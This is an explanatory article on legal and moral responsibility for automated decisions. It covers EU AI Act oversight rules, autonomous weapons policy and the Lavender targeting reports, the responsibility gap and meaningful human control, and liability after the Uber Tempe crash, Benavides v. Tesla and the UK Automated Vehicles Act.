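Workday cites its customers' control over hiring to argue both that it did not act as their agent and that they used its tools too differently for one trial to cover everyone. If the second argument succeeds, each applicant may have to show what a particular employer did with her rating. She would face the same difficulty as a borrower who has to prove how strongly a bank relied on her score.

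### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software as high-risk if it filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act places duties on both the supplier of a system and the organisation that uses it.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. This can apply to systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a person to assess, so a program that puts CVs into a common format might qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so software that predicts how well each applicant would do the job remains high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application.

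The AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make human review possible, in addition to meeting the Act's other requirements. Under the American rule for medical software, by contrast, a program can be exempt from device regulation if a doctor is able to review its advice.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system. The municipality's recruiters could disregard a score, so the tool might pass this part of the test even though they could not edit the ranking.

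Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a bank or employer that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The bank or employer must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

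Neither article specifies how many of 1,000 applications a person has to read. An employer could train its recruiter well, give her full authority to override the ranking and still show her only 20 names. A regulator might decide that this is not effective oversight, but the text is open to other readings. Green objects that human oversight rules can make a flawed system look acceptable, and that objection would apply here if regulators accepted the training and authority as sufficient.

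Brännström and colleagues make the related criticism that the Act classifies the product as high-risk, although much of the risk depends on how an employer uses it. The municipality's tool would fall into the same category in all three processes, but it would reject candidates by ranking in only one of them. The researchers propose classifying the use as well as the product.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028.

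Until then, rejected applicants in the EU have to rely mainly on discrimination law and the GDPR. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, so the 980 people who did not make the recruiter's list have a good argument that Article 22 protects them. If an outside supplier produced the ranking, they could also cite the SCHUFA case to argue that the ranking was itself a decision. But they would first need to find out that nobody had read their applications, and an employer that believes its recruiter makes the decisions may see no reason to tell them.

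## Recommended targets and autonomous weapons

Armed forces also use software that ranks people, and a wrong ranking can kill someone. Targeting software is a decision support system that searches intelligence for people, vehicles or buildings to attack and recommends them to an officer, who approves or rejects each one. An autonomous weapon chooses a target and attacks it without anyone approving that attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone isn't autonomous in this sense if its operator chooses the targets.

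Military policy and diplomacy have mostly dealt with autonomous weapons and left targeting software alone, because a person still approves each attack.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can stop in time, so it starts at level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation.

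A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the selected ones and decide when to fire. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. If she could select a class, the software would be deciding which tanks to destroy.

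Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defensive systems, such as one that protects a crewed ship from a sudden missile attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

Software that only proposes targets may fall outside the directive, because the directive covers only weapon systems and a program that compiles a list of names doesn't fire a weapon. If the program is part of a weapon system, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the targets. Either way, the software doesn't need the senior review. The directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, but it doesn't specify how long an operator should spend on a target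 or what evidence she should see.

Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, notes that the directive never defines this phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the latest revision a missed opportunity to clarify it. The think tank CNAS (2023) describes the phrase as central to the American position at the United Nations. American diplomats have defended its flexibility by arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. A crew facing an incoming missile has seconds to react, while officers planning a strike on a house may have days, but a flexible standard sets no minimum level of judgment for either group.

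In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. In mid-August, before that deadline, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 version. A newer text may have replaced it since.

### The UN talks

Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The mandate of the convention's expert group covers technologies "in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). Software that recommends targets to a person is therefore largely outside the discussion. Governments have addressed it mainly through separate, non-binding initiatives, such as the Political Declaration on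 military AI that the United States launched in 2023.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The convention's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States had suggested spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

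The conference gave the experts two more years to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the countries agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty, which 163 states had called for in October.

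Even a strong treaty might not affect targeting software. In drafting talks early in 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that don't allow meaningful human control, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. If a person's approval of each target counts as enough control under the final text, an army could comply by having officers approve a long list very quickly.

### What six officers said about Lavender

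The best-known account of such a list concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been involved in using AI to find targets.

According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for the same characteristics. It gave each person a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely he was to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months could raise the rating. Officers set the threshold above which a person became a potential target, and sometimes lowered it. At its peak, the system had marked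 about 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, the army checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that roughly 90% were linked to Hamas. It then approved wide use of the lists. The people marked by mistake included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that once belonged to a militant.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. The main check was that the target was a man, since Hamas's armed wing has no women. He felt he contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. Other software alerted the army when a marked man had gone home, and the air force often bombed him there. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted a strike on a junior militant even if it was expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

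If the error rate held for all 37,000 names, the list contained about 3,700 people with no real link to an armed group. Checking a target's sex would remove only the women among them. One officer working 40 hours a week could check the whole list in about five weeks at 20 seconds per name, or in nearly nine years at half an hour per name.

The 90% figure measures whether people had links to Hamas. Hamas also ran civilian services, so a link doesn't by itself show that the army could lawfully attack someone. If officers later lowered the rating needed to become a target, they probably let in more mistakes than the first sample contained.

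### What the military denied and what others confirmed

In a statement that The Guardian published the same day, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

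The Guardian also printed the officers' accounts, but they came from Abraham's interviews, so they are not a second source. Better evidence comes from *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists*, a separate Guardian report from April 2024. It describes a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer explained how his unit had used machine learning to find new suspected militants during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns*, a 2025 New York Times article based on interviews with American and Israeli officials, reported that Lavender predicted who else might belong to Hamas and that Israel used it early in the war to help choose targets.

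| Claim by +972's sources | Israeli military's position | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender predicted who was a militant | Denied; called it a database | Largely, from the lecture and The New York Times |
| It marked about 37,000 people | Denied that it was a list of approved targets | None published |
| About 10% of names were wrong | Gave no error rate | None published |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on an approval | Said analysts must examine each target independently | None published |

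Both accounts could be accurate, because the military's statement describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. Logs of what each officer opened, and for how long, could show whether practice matched the rules, but the military has not released any.

### What the law asks of the person who approves

The law of armed conflict sets the standard for such an approval. The clearest text is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but its main rules on attacks also bind them as customary law. Those who plan or decide on an attack must:

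1. Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a lawful one, which for a person usually means a fighter or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting.
2. Choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or keep it to a minimum, as far as feasible.
3. Refrain from the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
4. Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

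If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat him as one.

The law sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommended target. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a soldier under fire may lawfully decide almost at once. A strike on a man asleep at home is different, because officers can usually wait or look for a second source. American regulators likewise doubt that a doctor can review software's advice without time to check its basis.

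Several people can share the duties in Article 57, so twenty seconds might be enough for a final signature if other analysts had already verified the target and estimated the civilian harm. The officers' account is troubling because they say nobody had done this work for many of the junior targets.

The officer also needs to know why the software marked this man, how old the intelligence is, who else lives in the building and whether a smaller bomb would do. He can't learn any of this from a rating of 87. In its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required well-founded information about the target's identity and activities, and a thorough and independent investigation after the attack. An investigator could learn little from a record that contained only a rating and the officer's approval.

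### Targeting support in 2025 and 2026

Other armed forces have adopted similar tools. In 2025 NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and supports targeting and planning. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions the Pentagon's push to deploy AI-powered systems in its operations in Venezuela and Iran. In Ukraine and Gaza, people have used remotely controlled, AI-assisted weapons to strike targets, according to WGCU.

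*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports that the United States revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine says that a human currently initiates each action. It envisions future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". In the terms used for loan decisions, the human would move from in the loop to on the loop, and then out of the loop. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

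The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of these projects identify battlefield targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten officials can't represent 300 projects, and some of the projects surveyed were at an early stage. The department's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts.

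The Pentagon is preparing for more autonomy. A September 2026 memo orders a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

These sources show that armed forces use or are building such tools, but not how often officers reject a recommended target or how long they take to decide.

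### The case that software makes attacks more precise

Supporters of targeting software can point to the mistakes people make without it. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew thought it was a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. About a minute before firing, they sent headquarters the coordinates of their target. Headquarters had the hospital on its list of protected sites, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched.

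Software could have compared the two sets of coordinates almost instantly. Similar tools could warn that intelligence is out of date or that a family has returned to a house, and could suggest a smaller weapon or a better time to strike. An officer who has to search ten databases by hand will probably miss something, especially in the middle of the night. The law requires feasible precautions, so once such a tool is available and reliable, failing to use it could itself be a mistake.

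The precision of a guided bomb helps only if the target is right, and software that finds targets faster can also increase the number of attacks. Suppose officers working by hand approve 100 targets, of which 20% are wrong. With software they approve 1,000, of which 10% are wrong. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrong targets has risen from 20 to 100.

The benefits also depend on what the army does with the time it saves. Officers could use that time to check each target more carefully, but according to +972's sources, the Israeli army instead approved more targets and often used unguided bombs on junior militants to save expensive guided ones.

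### The responsibility gap

Philosophers were asking who would answer for autonomous machines long before Lavender. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) considers machines that learn after leaving the factory. We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because that person can predict and control what it does. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its maker can't fully predict what it will do, and its operator may not be able to either. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

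Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. He then considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it really makes its own choices, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
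- The commander sent the aircraft on its mission but did not choose this target and could not have foreseen the choice.
- The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense, because it can't suffer.

Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so using an autonomous weapon would be wrong if no one could be held responsible for the people it killed. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, told WGCU that she doubts autonomous weapons can tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender.

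A commander may know more than Sparrow allows. An artillery officer can't predict where each shell will land, but he knows roughly how far shells scatter, and we hold him responsible if he fires them near a school. If tests show that a weapon picks the wrong target once in 50 attacks, the commander who uses it accepts that risk. This reply is weaker if nobody has tested the weapon in similar conditions, or if it has changed since the tests.

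### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his effective control. This applies only if he knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

The doctrine of command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a weapon has no criminal intent. Human Rights Watch made this objection in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon intending to kill civilians can still be directly guilty, but Sparrow is worried about a different case.

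A subordinate who carelessly approves an attack recommended by targeting software can leave the same gap in criminal law as an autonomous weapon. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an officer who honestly believes a wrong recommendation doesn't intend to attack a civilian. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack could also qualify, but not a negligent one. After the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, the Pentagon disciplined 16 people, but none faced criminal charges because investigators found that the attack resulted from unintentional errors.

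### State responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a machine chose the target. If an attack breaks the law of armed conflict, the state owes compensation even if no individual has been found guilty.

Victims have few ways to enforce this duty. States are generally immune from claims in foreign courts over the acts of their armed forces, and the International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that accept its jurisdiction. Governments often make small payments without admitting that they broke the law, as the United States did after Kunduz. State responsibility also doesn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for the death.

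### Meaningful human control

The third reply is to design and use weapons so that the gap never opens. The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to describe what autonomous weapons should not be allowed to lose. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) give the most detailed definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They set two conditions:

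1. Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
2. Tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and understands that they are morally responsible for its effects.

Sparrow's aircraft fails the first condition, because the soldiers' surrender should have stopped it. A missile interceptor on a ship in empty waters might meet both conditions, even though nobody approves each shot. Lavender could fail both when an officer approves a target in 20 seconds, if the system ignores evidence that the man is a civilian and the officer doesn't know how it rated him. The definition groups systems differently from Directive 3000.09, which considers whether an operator selects the target, not how well she understands the system.

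Critics reply that neither condition is easy to test. Two governments could both endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about whether a particular weapon meets it. The American phrase about appropriate judgment has the same weakness.

### Who answers for a 20-second approval

An officer who approves every man on a list and rejects every woman has a share of responsibility close to zero in Douer and Meyer's formula, because anyone who knows the list can predict what he will do. But he can refuse, and he knows that many of the names are wrong, so he isn't blameless if he approves them without looking. He can't tell which ones are wrong by looking for 20 seconds, though, and a superior who gives him dozens to clear each day has made a proper check impossible. If he alone takes the blame, he is close to being a moral crumple zone.

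His approval gives investigators a name, but the decisions that mattered most came earlier. If the officers' account is right, other people had already accepted an error rate of 10%, chosen the rating that made a man a target, and decided how many civilians the army could kill along with him. They could predict that the software would wrongly mark thousands of men, though not which ones. Matthias's argument doesn't apply to them, since they had the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. There is no responsibility gap in this case, but the final signature may draw attention away from the people who made the earlier decisions.

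An army could make it easier to identify the people responsible by recording who set each threshold and how long officers spent on each target. It could also add the names of known civilians to training lists and count how many each officer rejects. The biggest obstacle is secrecy, which armies have good reasons to maintain about how they find their enemies, but which also prevents the families of people killed from learning whether anyone checked the names.

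## Supervised and self-driving cars

Driver-assistance software steers, brakes and accelerates without the driver approving each action, so the driver has to notice an error and intervene in time. An attack on a recommended target, by contrast, doesn't go ahead unless someone approves it.

Supervising a car that drives itself is different from reviewing a proposed decision. A loan officer knows that each file needs a decision, but a driver's car makes thousands of small adjustments on an ordinary trip, and usually nothing alerts her when one is wrong. At 45 mph, the car also travels 66 feet for every second she spends working out what is happening.

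Reliable software makes a car harder to supervise. If a system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, someone who drives 40 miles a day will go 250 days on average between mistakes, and may then have three seconds to correct one.

### Where the driving task passes to the system

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the software only assists, and a human driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A person in a Level 3 car must still take over when prompted, but at Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to.

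These levels describe what a car is designed to do. A company testing an unfinished Level 4 car on public roads may still need a safety driver to watch it constantly. The safety driver has the same task as a Level 2 driver, although the car seldom seems to need intervention.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's self-driving software, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

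| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
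| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly lost the record of Herzberg's movement as she walked across the road. It therefore predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

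Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the safety driver time to take over, but the car made no sound when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to make the impact less severe. When the alarm sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

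Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off during tests to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or reduced its force.

The NTSB also criticised how Uber supervised its drivers. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera faced the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the company's ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings.

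Vasquez spent 34% of her time looking down while the car was moving on public roads. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data did not support this. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone, but this account was never tested at trial.

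The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and prevent the crash. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

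These findings do not determine who is legally liable. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### What happened to Uber and the safety driver

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported, so no court decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Its chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk (2019), concluded in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) points out that she gave no further reasons. Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so she returned the case to Maricopa County.

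Vasquez faced a negligent homicide charge from September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, explains that her felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

### The moral crumple zone

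In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that an operator with little control over an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the technology. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots climbed until the plane stalled. American news reports focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the sensors, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the parts. Two of the three pilots also had little experience flying without heavy automation.

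Elish attributes part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot that hands over control with the required notice counts as working correctly, even if the pilots are in no state to take over. If the plane then crashes, investigators can find only human error. Uber's software also worked as its engineers intended when it held back the brakes.

Elish also discusses the Tempe crash. Before investigators had published their findings on the software, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she might still seek charges against the safety driver.

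Elish writes about how the public perceives blame, not legal liability, and her article appeared before prosecutors charged Vasquez. Even so, the criminal case ended much as her argument would suggest, with the safety driver convicted and the company not charged.

#### The duty to watch

Vasquez had accepted a duty to watch the road, and Uber was paying her to do it. Her training included practice with jaywalking pedestrians. Uber's rules required her to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and banned phones. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, stressed in a separate statement that she knew about the ban.

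Vasquez's job was to watch continuously, which would have given her several seconds to respond. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone could reasonably respond in an instant, which would have been a strong defence if her duty had begun with the alarm, 0.2 seconds before impact. She also had a working brake pedal, so she had far more control than the bankers who had to explain refusals they couldn't change.

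However, a duty to put away a phone is much easier to keep than a duty to stay alert for hours. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. If she had been looking ahead but daydreaming, she would be much harder to blame.

Vasquez was not purely a moral crumple zone, because she could probably have prevented the crash by doing her job. But Uber had relied on her attention while removing other protections, and it had already caught 18 drivers using phones. It could have reviewed the recordings more often, kept a second person in the car or left Volvo's emergency braking on. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person, kept the emergency braking on and installed a camera system that alerts a driver who looks away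 for several seconds.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a civil jury in Florida divided the fault between a driver and the company that built the car's driving system. A criminal court can convict or acquit a driver, but it doesn't divide fault in this way.

The case concerned a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

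McGee had settled with the victims separately, so the trial was about Tesla. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed McGee alone. It said he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and that no car could have prevented the crash.

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and left the rest of the fault with McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages:

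| Damages Tesla must pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |

The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in total losses. Punitive damages are meant to punish Tesla for its own conduct, so the jury did not reduce them by McGee's share.

The verdict treats driver inattention as something a manufacturer has to plan for. By 2019 Tesla had good reason to expect such inattention, because the NTSB had already found overreliance on automation in a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida. The agency then recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to detect when a driver stops paying attention. It has also noted that names such as "Autopilot" can add to public confusion about what these systems do.

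Tesla could reply that McGee was the driver and knew it. He was a customer, not an employee like Vasquez, so Tesla couldn't train him for three weeks or dismiss him for using a phone. But Tesla controlled the software, including where it would operate and how it would respond to an inattentive driver.

#### The appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than" supported the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

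Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026, including the Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group. Its *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive damages have no legal basis because the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. But a company can behave badly enough to deserve punishment even when someone else caused most of the harm, so McGee's larger share of responsibility does not decide whether punitive damages are justified. The group's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant.

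The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its partners object to the finding of liability itself. They argue that it would expand product liability law by requiring manufacturers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. A company can't easily predict which extra features a jury will later expect. But if meeting the industry standard always ruled out liability, manufacturers could avoid it by all leaving out the same protection.

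Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If it does neither, they ask it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in early August 2026.

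### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out in advance who answers for a self-driving car. It covers cars that the government has authorised as able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring them. The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on and she is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it. She is not guilty of any offence that results from the way the car drives itself.

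Suppose a user-in-charge is reading her email on the motorway when her car changes lanes carelessly and hits a van. Prosecutors could not charge her with careless driving. If the car had instead asked her to take over and she had ignored the request until the time limit passed, she would lose this protection for what happened next. She remains responsible for matters other than the driving, such as insurance and children's seat belts.

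Responsibility for the driving passes to a company called the "authorised self-driving entity". Every authorised car must have one, and its name appears on a public register, as the law firm SHMA explains. If a car can travel with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also oversee it. This operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Both the entity and the operator must be of good repute and have adequate finances.

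If a company's self-driving cars drive badly, the company mainly faces regulatory penalties, such as fines or the loss of its authorisation, rather than the criminal charges a driver could face. It can still commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information. Supporters of this approach can argue that a regulator is better placed than a criminal court to correct a fault across thousands of cars. Critics may feel that a fine is too mild when a driver could have gone to prison for the same death.

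An injured person doesn't have to wait for that process. Under a separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays for harm the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault.

The 2024 Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. Vasquez's car was an unfinished test vehicle and McGee's had driver assistance, so both still had to watch the road. The Act protects people who no longer have that duty, and drivers who supervise a system remain liable under ordinary traffic law.

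#### What has come into force

The government is bringing the Act into force in stages:

| Part of the Act | Position |
|---|---|
| Offences of tampering with self-driving equipment and fitting unsuitable parts, including software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
| Limits on marketing driver assistance as self-driving | Due on 7 January 2027 |
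| Protection for the user-in-charge | Not yet in force in the official text |

Digital Policy Alert records the first of these changes in *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* and the second in *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* gives the date for the marketing rules. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Until the protection takes effect, a British motorist who reads her email while her car steers itself can still be prosecuted for what the car does.

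### How driverless taxi operators answer for crashes now

Britain's new permits let companies run automated passenger services before the rest of the Act is in force. The section that provides civil penalties for breaking the permit rules is not in force yet.

In the United States, companies such as Waymo carry passengers in taxis with nobody in the driving seat. No federal law sets out who pays after a crash, so this depends mostly on state law. An injured person can sue the operator for negligence or the manufacturer for a defective product. California requires companies to hold at least $5 million in insurance or other funds for such claims. Many cases settle, so courts have had few chances to decide how carefully a driverless car must drive.

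Regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit. Companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can seek a recall of unsafe software. California can also suspend a company's permits. Traffic tickets have been harder to use against companies because police write them to drivers. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead.

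The best-known test of these powers followed a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise settled with the pedestrian. It later paid a $500,000 criminal fine because its report to federal investigators had left out the dragging.

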